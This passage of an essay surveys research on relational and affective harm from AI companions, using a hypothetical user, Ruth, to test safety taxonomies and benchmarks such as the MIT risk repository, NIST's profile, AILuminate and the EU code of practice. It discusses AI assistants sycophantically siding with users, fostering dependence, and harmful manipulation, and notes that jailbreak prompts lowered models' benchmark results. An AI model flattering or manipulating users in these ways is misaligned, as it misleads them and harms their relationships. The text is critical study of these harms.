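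The remaining dimension is harm to third parties. When the assistant agrees that Ruth's partner was unfair, it takes sides against someone who never used it and has no way to contest what it said about him. Ifländer and colleagues call this "sycophantic triangulation", after sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) suggest that the effects may extend further, as habits people form with chatbots spread through their dealings with one another.

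### Harm that the user does not notice

Ifländer and colleagues describe affective harms as "cumulative, relational, and self-concealing". The boldest of these claims is that the harms conceal themselves. Ifländer and colleagues argue that emotions direct attention, so what a person cares about determines what she notices. If a system gradually reshapes her feelings, it may also remove the feelings that would have made her notice something was missing. By May, Ruth may no longer want to go to the weekly dinner, and so may not miss it. Relational harm can also stay hidden simply because comfort does not feel like a loss while it lasts.

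If this view is right, ordinary training makes relational harm worse. Human raters typically prefer warm, agreeable replies, and the model learns to produce more of them. Because raters typically judge replies one at a time, they don't see the effect of a month of such replies. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) similarly argues that satisfaction and preference data capture the immediate benefits of companionship, but that its effect on long-term relational health is much harder for alignment methods to detect.

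This argument could make harm hard to disprove, because a user's contentment no longer counts as evidence against harm if she may be a victim who cannot tell. People also change what they want for good reasons, and Ruth may have outgrown the dinners. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that advice is often meant to change people, so a change in a user is not in itself evidence of harm. An assessment has to specify an adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to the use of AI. The paper also warns that if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both.

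Researchers can still test for hidden harm under these rules. They could ask people at the start of a study how often they see friends and what change they would regret, then follow them and a comparison group. They could also ask the friends. Ifländer and colleagues' argument allows this, since they say only that users' reports at the time cannot settle the matter alone.

### Auditing interactions and typing situations

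*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* relies on users' own reports, which Ifländer and colleagues distrust. It covers harms that users can identify themselves. It argues that most audits wrongly assume that researchers can specify harm outside real use, that members of a demographic group experience it alike, and that it stays the same over time. For example, a user who at first enjoys food recommendations based on her culture may later find them reductive. The paper therefore proposes auditing during the interaction. Users could mark a reply as harmful, explain why if they wished, and adopt or reject descriptions written by other users. Leaving the system to infer each person's sensitivities would be unfair, because people whose views differ from its defaults would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves.

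Ruth would have used such a button in June, but in April she had nothing to report. This kind of auditing could find injuries that no outside researcher would think to look for, but it would miss any harm that stays hidden from the user.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, want the system to recognise trouble without waiting for a complaint. They criticise two common approaches. One restricts emotional conversation for everybody. This takes support away from isolated people and may not prevent much harm, since an emotionally reserved assistant that is always available can also displace friends. The other gives special protection to listed groups, such as minors and older adults. No such list is ever complete. Ruth would not be on one, and people who are not vulnerable now may become so after a divorce or a lost job.

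They propose classifying situations instead of people. A vulnerability situation combines the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the pattern the relationship is taking, and the setting, which includes the system's memory and the company's incentives. There are five types:

- physical, where the user's safety or health is under threat;
- emotional, where she is struggling to regulate her feelings;
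- cognitive, where the exchange may distort her beliefs;
- autonomy, where her decisions may stop being her own;
- relational, where attachment leaves her exposed to how the system responds.

One conversation can belong to several types. When Ruth asks late at night whether to leave her partner, the conversation could be emotional, relational and a matter of autonomy at once. Group membership still raises the starting level of protection, but it does not determine the response on its own. Xu and colleagues consider that higher starting level indispensable for children, because a child may be learning what a relationship is from a machine without the conversation showing any sign of it.

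Their safeguards are hard to reconcile with the relational type of vulnerability. They want assessments to expire when the situation ends, to avoid labelling people, but they also say that relational vulnerability is visible only across conversations. A system that discards its earlier assessments cannot notice that a user's weekly dinner became monthly and then stopped. Keeping a running record, however, comes close to building the lasting profile they reject. They acknowledge that their requirements exceed what current systems reliably deliver.

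Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, turn the state of the relationship into something a program can track. They describe five stages, numbered 0 to 4. The user treats the system as a tool, attributes thoughts and feelings to it, adapts her behavior to its apparent social role, becomes attached in a way that extends into daily life, and finally lets it displace human relationships. The system cannot observe the stage directly, so it estimates it from cues in her messages. It then plans several turns ahead, choosing between strategies such as reinforcing companionship and maintaining boundaries. It may use a plan only if

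min over θ of Pr(no harmful stage in the next L turns | θ, plan) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ ranges over different models of how the user might react, L is the number of turns considered, and δ is the risk the designers will tolerate. Suppose δ is 0.05 and Ruth's chance of staying out of the harmful stages is 0.99, 0.97 and 0.93 under three different models. The system must reject the plan because the lowest of these probabilities is below 0.95.

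This shows that designers can state a safety requirement for a relationship as precisely as for a reply, but not that the requirement protects anyone. Picano and Niyato tested the planner in simulation, where they set the odds of moving between stages themselves. They also fix in advance the stage at which harm begins, and use the same stage for every user. Nguyen and colleagues rightly separate overreliance from harm, since either can occur without the other.

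### Whether cumulative harm needs its own category

Ifländer and colleagues conclude that affective safety "cannot be addressed through extensions of existing frameworks", largely because the harms accumulate in ways that tools for checking individual outputs cannot detect. Part of this inference is sound. If harm depends on a sequence of replies, finding each reply safe does not show that sustained use is safe. Li and colleagues call it "trajectory neglect" when harms that depend on a history of use are underestimated.

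But when tests miss a harm, it doesn't follow that the taxonomy lacks a category for it. Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to manipulation, biased decisions in institutions and privacy. A user may mention her street, her shift pattern and her holiday dates in separate conversations, and together they reveal when her house is empty. Evaluators would need a longer test to catch this, but the harm is still a loss of privacy.

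The affective taxonomy does not depend on accumulation either, since it has a column for single-turn harms, such as a chatbot's bad reply to someone in crisis. Ifländer and colleagues say the field most urgently needs multi-turn tests, better annotation and measures of dependency, all of which an existing safety programme could adopt. Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, propose an addition of this kind to complement current evaluations. They would use test scenarios, expert ratings and AI graders to judge whether an interaction leaves users better or worse able to think, feel and decide for themselves. In their example, one system accepts a user's assumption that someone acted maliciously and recommends confronting them, while another acknowledges the hurt and keeps other explanations open. A grader could tell the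 two apart from a single reply. Economides, Sacher and colleagues accept that only studies of real users can validate their approach.

The argument for a separate class therefore needs another premise. Ifländer and colleagues suggest one when they trace affective harms to training that rewards engagement, agreement and satisfaction over accuracy and long-term well-being. A common cause would be a good reason to tackle these harms together. But the same training can make a model endorse a user's mistaken arithmetic, which is an ordinary failure of accuracy, so the cause does not distinguish affective harms from other failures.

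They also say that no framework focused on individuals can capture harm to people like Ruth's partner. That is true of a framework that counts only harm to the user. But Ibrahim and colleagues already include users who unintentionally harm someone else, such as a manager who trusts a biased model and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. The fact that relational harms depend on human emotion doesn't make them a separate kind of risk either, because toxic language would also do much less damage to beings without feelings, and the usual tests cover it.

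Evidence for a new category would be an injury that the existing ones still missed after evaluators had followed real users for months. Suppose that a year later Ruth is calm and well informed, nobody has deceived her, and she could easily give up the assistant, but she has lost all patience with people who disagree with her. If that is a harm, categories built around distress, false belief, manipulation or dependence would all miss it. Even then, adding one entry to a list might be enough. A whole class would be justified only if its members shared something useful, such as a method of detection or a safeguard that worked better for them than a general one.

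Tan and colleagues report this kind of evidence, but for AI agents that help one person manipulate another. In automated grading, a safeguard designed for relational manipulation outperformed generic safety instructions. In a similar experiment on AI companions, one team would use the existing categories and longer tests, a second team would use those plus a relational category, and researchers would compare what the teams found. Ifländer and colleagues make a conceptual argument but don't report such a comparison.

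A separate category for relational harm is easier to defend on practical grounds. Li and colleagues observe that a failure with a clear record is easier to reproduce and assign to a team, while a concern that needs long observation may be harder to fit into the same workflow. A separate category could lead to a budget for relational harm and someone responsible for it, even if it is no different in kind from harms already on the list.

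## The view that safety should not be widened to include it

Work on relational harm would take money and staff from other work, perhaps from the tests that check whether a model gives advice on suicide or weapons. People who want to keep the definition of safety narrower can accept that something went wrong for Ruth and still say that her case is a matter for ethics, consumer protection or her own judgment. Their argument draws on safety engineering and on philosophical defences of friendship with machines, though several of the writers they rely on were not discussing relational harm.

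### How far the word "safety" has stretched

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam named the gradual widening of harm-related concepts "concept creep". In the 1970s, for example, bullying meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone weaker. Researchers later applied the word to milder acts, including unintentional and one-off ones (vertical creep), and to new kinds of behavior, such as shunning a colleague (horizontal creep). Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that "safety" has crept in both directions in discussions of AI.

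Their baseline comes from safety science, the engineering discipline behind international standards for cars and industrial electronics. A system is safe in this field if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and the acceptable level varies by industry and use. Harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. Damage to health includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, but not low spirits.

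People have stretched the concept of AI safety horizontally to cover biased hiring, damage to democracy and the possible extinction of humanity, and vertically to cover emotional well-being. Relational harm would stretch it in both directions. Ruth's bad nights after the June update are much milder than trauma, and the end of a weekly dinner is not in itself damage to health, property or the environment. A relational wrong is even further from the baseline, because it need not be a harm at all.

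Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening is good or bad overall, but opponents can use the drawbacks they describe. One is that the term "safety" becomes overloaded. After the UK's AI summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to making the US agency that protects workers from physical injury responsible for preventing discrimination too. Another drawback is vagueness, which obscures which benchmarks measure safety and what a company gives up to achieve it. At worst, vagueness allows "safetywashing", presenting a general gain in capability as a gain in safety. For instance, a company might improve its AI companion's memory and report this as progress on relational safety. Psychologists also warn that wide concepts of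 harm can turn ordinary experience into pathology and make severe cases seem trivial. If a chatbot that turns brisk and a chatbot that encourages suicide are both safety failures, the second may start to sound less serious.

Fearnley and Habli also describe benefits. In industries such as nuclear power, developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When safety can mean many things, developers have to specify which harms they have dealt with and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

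Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, offer the best reply to the whole argument. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They say many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. They are less interested in how people use the term than in which concept would be best, because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom governments consult. Under a wide concept, people can compare all efforts to reduce harm on their merits. One taxonomy they count as safety research already lists overreliance on models as a harm to autonomy.

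This definition is wide but reasonably clear, so it largely avoids the charge of vagueness. The charge of overload is harder to answer, although a field can recognise a harm and still give it low priority. The engineering baseline is also awkward for AI safety researchers to defend because, on Fearnley and Habli's account, it excludes losing control of a superintelligent system as well as Ruth's dinners. Anyone who wants to include loss of control needs a reason other than tradition to exclude the dinners. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is still limited to harm, however, so it would cover Ruth's lapsed friendships but not her complaint in July.

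### What existing methods can assess

Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk of What?* that safety assessments should include psychological harm but not systemic harm, which is damage that spreads through communities and institutions, such as discrimination in court decisions. Their main reason is practical. A safety assessor has to identify risks, analyse them and judge whether they are acceptable, and can hardly begin to do this for systemic harms because they develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and economics. They cite earlier work that calls such risks in some sense "non-testable", because nobody can identify them directly from a model's outputs.

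They consider psychological harm more manageable, partly because researchers already have tools for measuring distress. They define it as emotional or mental suffering or distress, a low threshold that includes frustration and sadness as well as mental illness. If assessors counted only diagnosed conditions, they would miss much of what users go through. A chatbot that upsets users may still count as safe, because the risk of upset may be acceptable.

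They use a bow-tie diagram to show that existing methods are sufficient. The assessor writes an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and reactive controls go between the event and its consequences. In their example, the event is a chatbot producing toxic content. Poor monitoring is a cause, testing with hostile prompts is a preventive control, and limiting how much people can use the chatbot is a reactive control.

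Ruth's case fits this diagram well. The event is a sudden change in an assistant that people confide in, and one cause is a release process that checks only for bad replies. Advance notice would be a preventive control. The consequences include distress and lost sleep. A reactive control might let users go back to the old version for a few weeks.

The spring is harder to fit because there is no single event to put in the middle, only three months of small changes, and if Ruth doesn't miss the dinners, there is no distress to put on the right. One of the taxonomies that Fearnley and colleagues cite for systemic harms also includes interpersonal harm, meaning harm to relationships between people. Their position therefore includes relational harm that causes distress, such as grief after an update or worsening depression. It seems to leave out a friendship that fades painlessly, and it certainly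 leaves out a general decline in people's patience with one another. Fearnley and colleagues assign what they leave out to ethics, which they say deals with a much wider range of harms than safety does.

The weakness of this argument is that methods change. Fearnley and colleagues themselves observe that safety engineers learned to assess environmental damage by working with outside specialists, and recommend doing the same with mental health professionals. Sociologists could presumably help assess harm to friendships. Ruth's case also lacks most of what makes systemic harm intractable, since it involves one user, one product and a few months, and a researcher could count the dinners.

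Fearnley and colleagues even include a harm that builds up in much the same way. Dora, an automated voice assistant, holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If it handles all the easy cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner, though no single call would cause this. If assessors can assess that harm, they can probably assess the harm to a user who gradually stops seeing her friends. The practical objection is much stronger against claims about whole societies. For instance, Ifländer and colleagues suggest that widespread loneliness leaves populations open to companies that exploit their emotional needs, and it is hard to see how anyone could assess that risk for a single product.

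### Reducing relational harm to familiar complaints

A sceptic can accept that all the injuries in Ruth's story are real and still deny that they need their own category. On this view, each bad case consists of manipulation, loss of privacy, bad advice or unfair dealing, and a company that fixed those would have nothing left to fix. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* partly fits this view, because it traces harms to particular design features that a company could change. Fearnley and colleagues also use no relational category when they discuss a 2024 lawsuit, which they treat as a case of manipulation. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that his long conversations with a chatbot had isolated him and worsened his depression. The company denied the allegations.

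To test the sceptic's claim, one can assign each part of a case to a familiar category and see what remains.

| Part of Ruth's case | Familiar category | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant judged quarrels after hearing one side | Bad advice | Nothing, if better advice would have prevented the damage |
| The company may hold three months of confidences | Loss of privacy, if it leaks or misuses them | Otherwise, the company's advantage in knowledge |
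| The assistant was agreeable and always available | Manipulation, if the company meant to exploit loneliness | Otherwise, her habit of turning to it first |
| The company changed the assistant without notice | Unfair dealing | Any distress that notice would not have prevented |
| The weekly dinner stopped | None, if nothing above caused it | The loss of her friends' company |

The familiar categories account for most of the case, and the main thing left over is the dinner. The sceptic replies that if losing it hurts Ruth, the loss is a psychological harm, which Fearnley and colleagues already accept. If it doesn't hurt her, she has only changed how she spends her evenings, as people do when they take a demanding job or fall in love.

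But psychological harm was not one of the four categories. The sceptic has to add it because injuries can occur that fit none of them. Nobody manipulates or misleads the clinicians who work alongside Dora, for example. Once the list includes a category that broad, nearly every relational injury fits somewhere, and the two sides disagree mostly about whether relational harm should be its own category or part of another.

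Ifländer and colleagues would say something is still missing. They call the hidden reshaping of a user's feelings affective self-alienation and compare it to adaptive preferences, which people form when they learn to want only what their circumstances allow. They argue that the two differ because an AI system acts on the feelings themselves, not on a person's options or beliefs. If this is how Ruth stopped caring about her friends, she has lost something even though she feels no distress and nobody deceived her.

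This is the strongest candidate for a harm that the familiar categories miss, though an assessor would still have to distinguish it from an ordinary change of mind.

Now suppose a charity runs Ruth's assistant. The charity tells her plainly that she is talking to a program, keeps her messages private and makes no money from them. The assistant gives her sound advice, including to go to the dinners, and she goes. In three years the charity never releases an update that upsets her. None of the five categories applies, and there is no self-alienation either.

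Only unilateral relationship revision power remains, which is the charity's ability to rewrite the assistant from outside the conversation. Lange holds that this power is enough for a pro tanto wrong if the design invites the expectations people have of a personal relationship. The sceptic's test therefore fails for this wrong, though it works for nearly all of the injuries.

That result supports the case for widening safety less than it first appears to. Lange concludes that improving an AI's behavior, alignment or safety cannot by itself solve the problem, and calls for outside constraints on providers, such as independent review of updates. A sceptic could agree and add that a complaint is not about safety if it would remain even after the assistant behaved better.

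Safety engineers partly answer this by treating safety as a property of a whole system in use, including the people and organisations around it. An unchecked power to change a product is part of that system, and it could lead to harm if, for example, the charity's next director is careless. But this argument treats the power as a risk of later harm, which is not Lange's complaint.

### The defence of unequal and artificial relationships

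Even the complaint about power needs to explain what is wrong with inequality, since people accept a lot of it. A patient knows less than her doctor and needs the doctor more than the doctor needs her. A teacher sets a pupil's work and marks it. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) describes relational norms as socially prescribed sets of cooperative functions, and these clearly differ between relationships. For example, most people want a teacher to correct them but would resent it from a friend.

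Although a doctor, unlike an AI system, has a conscience and a reputation to lose, the patient's benefit from treatment does not depend on the doctor needing anything from her. A lack of mutual need is therefore not always harmful, which counts against the claim by Ifländer and colleagues that the one-sidedness of a bond with an AI is a source of harm in itself.

A better reply is that patients can reasonably defer to doctors because doctors answer to them and to a profession, and because patients can usually find another doctor. Lange extends the argument about revision power to AI therapists and tutors. A provider could alter the therapist's personality during treatment, or change how the tutor teaches halfway through a course. A hospital can dismiss a doctor but cannot alter her personality. The comparison with a nanny in *Relational norms for human-AI cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann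 and colleagues, 2025) fails for the same reason. The comparison with doctors therefore justifies inequality of knowledge and need, but it does much less to justify the provider's control.

The other half of the defence concerns artificial relationships. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, Danaher (2019) argues that people can reasonably regard robots as virtue friends, despite critics' objection that robots can only fake the cues of friendship. Virtue friendship is the most demanding standard, and Aristotle considered it the best kind of friendship. Virtue friends value each other's character and wish each other well for their own sake. Danaher adds that even if people cannot reasonably regard robots this way, robots can fill other important roles that friends play and can complement friendships between people.

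The claim about virtue friendship is contentious, but the fallback is enough to defend Ruth. She needed the assistant to help her think at one in the morning, not to have a good character. An article republished by the World Economic Forum (2021) suggests that the standard is too strict. Its author and a colleague reviewed research on human relationships and found that many friendships people value fall short of Aristotle's ideal. *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good* (Munn and Weijers, 2025) likewise defends a more flexible idea of friendship that an AI could satisfy today.

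The philosopher Sven Nyholm is more cautious. According to Lange's summary, he regards relationships between humans and robots as genuine but asymmetric. Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?* reports his advice to be open to new ways of interacting with robots but stay critical, because robots can harm people more easily than they can help or improve them. He also thinks robots cannot create intimate connections because they have no emotions. His advice supports only part of the case for leaving such relationships alone, since it gives adults a reason to experiment but also gives safety researchers a reason to keep watching.

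Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, disagrees with Danaher. Helton argues that a language model cannot care about anyone for that person's own sake, and that nobody can care about it for its own sake, so the relationship is not a friendship however passionate the human's attachment. Helton also holds that relationships that mimic friendship in a certain way are bad in themselves. If Helton is right, even the charity's happy user has something bad in her life. But this is a claim about what makes a life go well. It would be odd to call a product unsafe because it poorly imitates something valuable, and people are free to spend their time on things that others consider worthless.

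The charge of paternalism rests on that freedom. Hornsby distinguishes deluded users, who believe that a robot is their friend, from users who knowingly play an imaginative game of friendship. A safety team that counts attachment itself as a symptom would treat both groups as ill. It could also mistake sensible behavior for compulsion. A user might start saving old conversations, comparing versions of the assistant and trying its rivals, and Lange suggests that this may be a rational response to depending on something that another party can change at any time.

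The charge is a good reason not to count attachment alone as harm, particularly when, as Lange notes, companion users report social benefits where non-users predict damage. But it does not rule out every safeguard. In *Captive friends*, Weijers (2025) defends human-AI friendship but worries that a companion that can never leave may be bad for the user's character. Weijers would require that the AI be able to end the relationship after trying to fix the problem and warning the user. But because the provider determines how the AI behaves, this rule could also give the provider another way to end the relationship.

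Respect for adults' choices also counts against the June update. If Ruth was entitled to choose an attachment that other people find odd, she has some reason to object when a company decides, without consulting her, that she should have less of it.

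## What current safety taxonomies and tests cover

Both sides of this argument make claims about documents that anyone can check. Ifländer and colleagues write of slow emotional harm that "current frameworks have no vocabulary for it". Sceptics answer that familiar categories already cover nearly every real injury. Four questions, put to each document in turn, help to settle who is right:

1. Does it name dependence on AI, or loss of agency?
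2. Does a test come with that entry?
3. Does the test run over many turns or sessions?
4. Does the document record who can change the system, and whether a user can contest a change?

The question about who can change the system is included because, even though Ruth is fine in July, she might still object that the company could rewrite her assistant again at any time.

### Lists that already name dependence

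*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them into seven domains. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes one domain, human-computer interaction, as covering "problematic relationships between humans and AI systems". This domain has two subdomains. The first, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers users who treat AI systems as human, or trust or rely on them, in ways that lead to "emotional or material dependence". According to the entry, overreliance can also "compromise autonomy and weaken social ties". The second, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may end up feeling disempowered or becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

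At least this taxonomy has terms for these harms. Ruth's lapsed dinner is a weakened social tie. Her questions in May about the job and her partner might count as lost agency if she let the assistant decide, though asking for advice is not delegating.

The June update is harder to place. The repository's entry on centralised power concerns the concentration of power and resources in certain groups and the resulting inequality. It would not apply if fifty equally matched companies each had complete control over their own users' assistants. The closest wording is in an entry on jobs, which mentions "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers". If it referred to users and providers instead, it would fairly describe what worries critics of AI companions. Another entry covers the difficulty of holding people accountable, but the cause given is that nobody can explain how an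 AI system reached its decision, whereas Ruth would have no say in the update even if it were perfectly explained to her.

The repository also classifies each risk by whether an AI or a human caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. This separates the two halves of Ruth's story fairly well. The drift in the spring would count as caused by the AI, unintentionally, after release, and the update as a deliberate human decision. But because the scheme classifies risks by what caused them, it would not record the company's power to change the assistant if the company had never used it.

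The MIT AI Risk Repository is meant as a common reference for developers, auditors and policymakers, and it includes no tests. It draws its risks from frameworks that other people wrote. When it launched, 41% of those frameworks considered human-computer interaction and 44% considered misinformation, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The 41% figure is out of date, because the repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more frameworks and about 200 more risk categories. It also overstated attention to relational harm, because the human-computer interaction domain includes cases such as people wrongly trusting an AI system in a medical emergency.

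The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a voluntary profile to guide companies on generative AI. One of the profile's twelve risks, Human-AI Configuration, covers arrangements in which people inappropriately treat a system as human or experience "automation bias, over-reliance, or emotional entanglement". Most of the explanation is about misplaced trust at work, including experts who needlessly avoid a useful system. Emotional entanglement gets one sentence, about its potential negative psychological impacts.

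In its suggested actions, NIST advises organisations to consider emotional entanglement when they sort systems into risk tiers, and again when they retire a system, alongside data retention and security. It also suggests a communication plan for deactivating a system, with reasons, workarounds and alternatives. This advice would have fitted Ruth's case closely if her company had treated the June update as retiring the old assistant. But the app kept its name and her chat history, so the company could call the change an improvement and never consult the guidance on retirement. This is a practical consequence of Lange's point about replacing a participant while the conversation formally continues.

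NIST's guidance on measuring entanglement is much vaguer than its guidance on measuring bias. For bias, it names benchmarks such as Winogender Schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. For Human-AI Configuration, it suggests recording human-like design, including human images and mentions of human feelings, and monitoring how people and systems work together. Counting how often an assistant mentions feelings measures a possible cause of dependence, but not whether anyone has become dependent. NIST also asks organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, so a company could follow the guidance by writing down that it does not measure dependence.

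What counts as harm can depend heavily on the comparison. In a footnote on bias, NIST highlights cases where someone is worse off than "in the absence of any AI system", because the harm is then unambiguous. A company that applied this baseline to emotional entanglement would compare Ruth only with someone who had no assistant, not with someone whose assistant was better designed.

NIST is also the only one of these bodies that comes close to addressing how users could contest a change. It recommends processes through which users can "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and feedback mechanisms with instructions for any recourse that exists. But none of the five actions under the heading about appeals sets up an appeal. They cover impact assessments, studies of how users perceive content, bias, training materials and feedback about where content came from. This is partly because the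 working group behind the profile limited itself to governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. Even a right to appeal an outcome, such as a refused request, would not obviously let Ruth appeal the decision to make her assistant brisker.

### A test without the category

The MLCommons benchmark, by contrast, has no entry for dependence. It sorts hazards into physical, nonphysical and contextual groups. The nonphysical group consists of intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy, although *AILuminate* describes it as risks that may cause "psychological, social, or economic damage", which could include harm like Ruth's.

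Parts of Ruth's case relate to these definitions. Nonviolent crimes include psychological abuse, so that category would cover a reply that urged her to threaten her partner, but not forty replies that took her side. A reply is defamatory only if it is verifiably false and likely to damage a living person's reputation, so "he was being unfair" doesn't qualify because it is an opinion. The privacy category would cover a reply that disclosed someone's home address or bank details, but not the confidences the company may be storing, because graders look only at replies.

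Other rules are looser. Under suicide and self-harm, a reply may encourage a risky activity, such as smoking or an extreme sport, if self-harm is not the aim. Encouraging someone to stay in and chat would clearly be allowed. If Ruth asked about breaking the lease she shares with her partner, the reply would count as legal advice and need a disclaimer. Graders check for the disclaimer but are told not to assess whether the advice is accurate. The benchmark therefore only partly covers the sceptic's category of bad advice, which accounted for much of what happened in the spring, because it does not test the quality of the advice.

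The category closest to companion apps is sexual content, which rules out pornography and "direct erotic chat". Whoever applies the standard may turn this category off for products where such content is intended. With it on, the Replika update that upset users should have improved the app's results. Those users were upset by the change itself, which the benchmark doesn't measure because the benchmark only covers a product as it is on the day of the test.

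The rule about fiction would also be hard to apply to companion apps. Characters in a story may say things that would be a violation if the AI said them in its own voice, as when one bank robber encourages another. Many companions are characters by design, so a grader would have to decide whether a companion that has been a user's boyfriend for two years is speaking in a narrative or in a conversation.

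The benchmark's first release had two sets of prompts, each with 1,000 per category, written for two personas. Both personas are "malicious or vulnerable" people seeking a hazardous reply. One asks for it directly, while the other knows a little about AI safety and gives a misleading excuse, such as being a researcher. None of the prompts come from a user who pastes in a text message and asks whether it was rude.

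MLCommons grades a product by comparing its number of violating replies with a reference system's. A product earns "Very Good" if it produces fewer than half as many as the reference, and "Good" if it produces between half and one and a half times as many. If the reference gave 40 violating replies, a product with 15 would be "Very Good" and one with 70 would be "Fair". "Excellent" requires a violation rate below 0.1%. Several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" under ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but every model did worse when testers used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards.

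These facts about how well models resist bad requests are useful, but we can't learn anything about Ruth from them. The grade is based on the share of replies that are violations. If each of the several hundred replies she received between March and June had gone to a different person, the count would be the same. What made those months a relationship (one person, one order of events, the gaps in between) has no effect on the score, and adding more prompts would not change that.

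MLCommons says its benchmark is "limited to content only type of hazards" because it looks at single replies. For the same reason, the benchmark leaves out even bias, which few people would call a fringe concern. Since the test format limited which hazards could be listed, the absence of dependence doesn't show that experts judged it to be outside AI safety.

This gap is not about to close. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 test prompts and 109 benchmarked models, still across twelve categories, and newer work on AI agents, images and attacks that defeat safeguards. The earlier paper promised assessments of longer conversations and a more expert attacker who adapts to each reply. A test built around that attacker would run for many turns but still check for one bad answer at the end.

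### Manipulation as a named risk

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risks and includes an obligation to test for them. It is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed it would apply to between five and fifteen providers, and when the final version came out, they gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples.

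The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign it to always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition emphasizes "multi-turn interactions" and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. On both points, it is closer to Ifländer and colleagues' account of hidden harm than anything in the MLCommons standard is.

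Ruth's case still falls outside the definition because she is one person and not a decision-maker. If the same assistant drew a million people away from their friends, the number affected would be large enough, but an assistant that is agreeable because raters liked agreeable replies has no strategy and no target. The definition fits a propaganda campaign or the blackmail of a minister much better than a slow change that nobody planned.

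The code's entry on loss of control concerns humans who can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In June the humans at Ruth's company could do all of this, and she complains that they did. A provider that eliminated this risk would have complete control over the model, which is the power Lange objects to. The two concerns are compatible, since a company could keep the ability to shut down a dangerous model at once and still owe its users a month's notice before changing a pleasant one. But preventing loss of control does not limit a provider's control over its users, and the code has no matching entry for that risk.

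Companies must also look for risks beyond the four named ones, and the examples they must consider include risks to "public mental health" and risks from concentrated power. This requirement is the document's strongest basis for covering relational harm. However, a risk counts as systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market, can spread at scale, and is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could reasonably object that relational harm fails the last test, because Replika's users were already deeply attached in February 2023 to software far weaker than today's most advanced models. That objection could be answered by arguing that better memory and more persuasive conversation make attachment stronger and more common, as Kirk and colleagues expect. This is an empirical claim, which the company itself would assess.

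The chapter also mentions "asymmetric impact", where a few actors or events can have a disproportionate effect, as a feature that makes a risk more systemic. An update that changes millions of assistants overnight would be an example. The term describes an asymmetry between a cause and its effects, so it doesn't cover whether users depend on the provider more than the provider depends on them.

The chapter is also limited to models and does not cover the products built on them. Assessors should consider how others will foreseeably use a model, including the software around it. But a start-up that rents a model and gives it a loving persona has no duties under the chapter, even though the start-up may choose the persona, the memory settings and the timing of updates.

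The code sets strict requirements for the evaluations it does require: results must be valid and reproducible, testers must have expertise in the risk, and test conditions should match expected use. Independent outsiders must normally run evaluations too. For most systemic risks, the chapter gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of enough time to design, run and analyse a test. In Ruth's case, four weeks from the start of March would have ended before she had told the assistant anything about her partner. Companies must also monitor their models after release, which allows longer observation.

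Harmful manipulation is a named risk, but a taskforce of companies that signed the code was still examining how to identify such scenarios at its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

One signatory's laboratory has gone some way toward an answer. Google DeepMind (2026) added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous capabilities. The level is meant to identify models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically. The laboratory also published a way of testing for manipulation that uses human participants:

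1. Researchers recruit people and measure their attitudes.
2. They assign each person at random to one of three conditions, called non-AI baseline, non-explicit steering and explicit steering.
3. They measure attitudes again, observe what people do, survey them and explain the purpose of the study.

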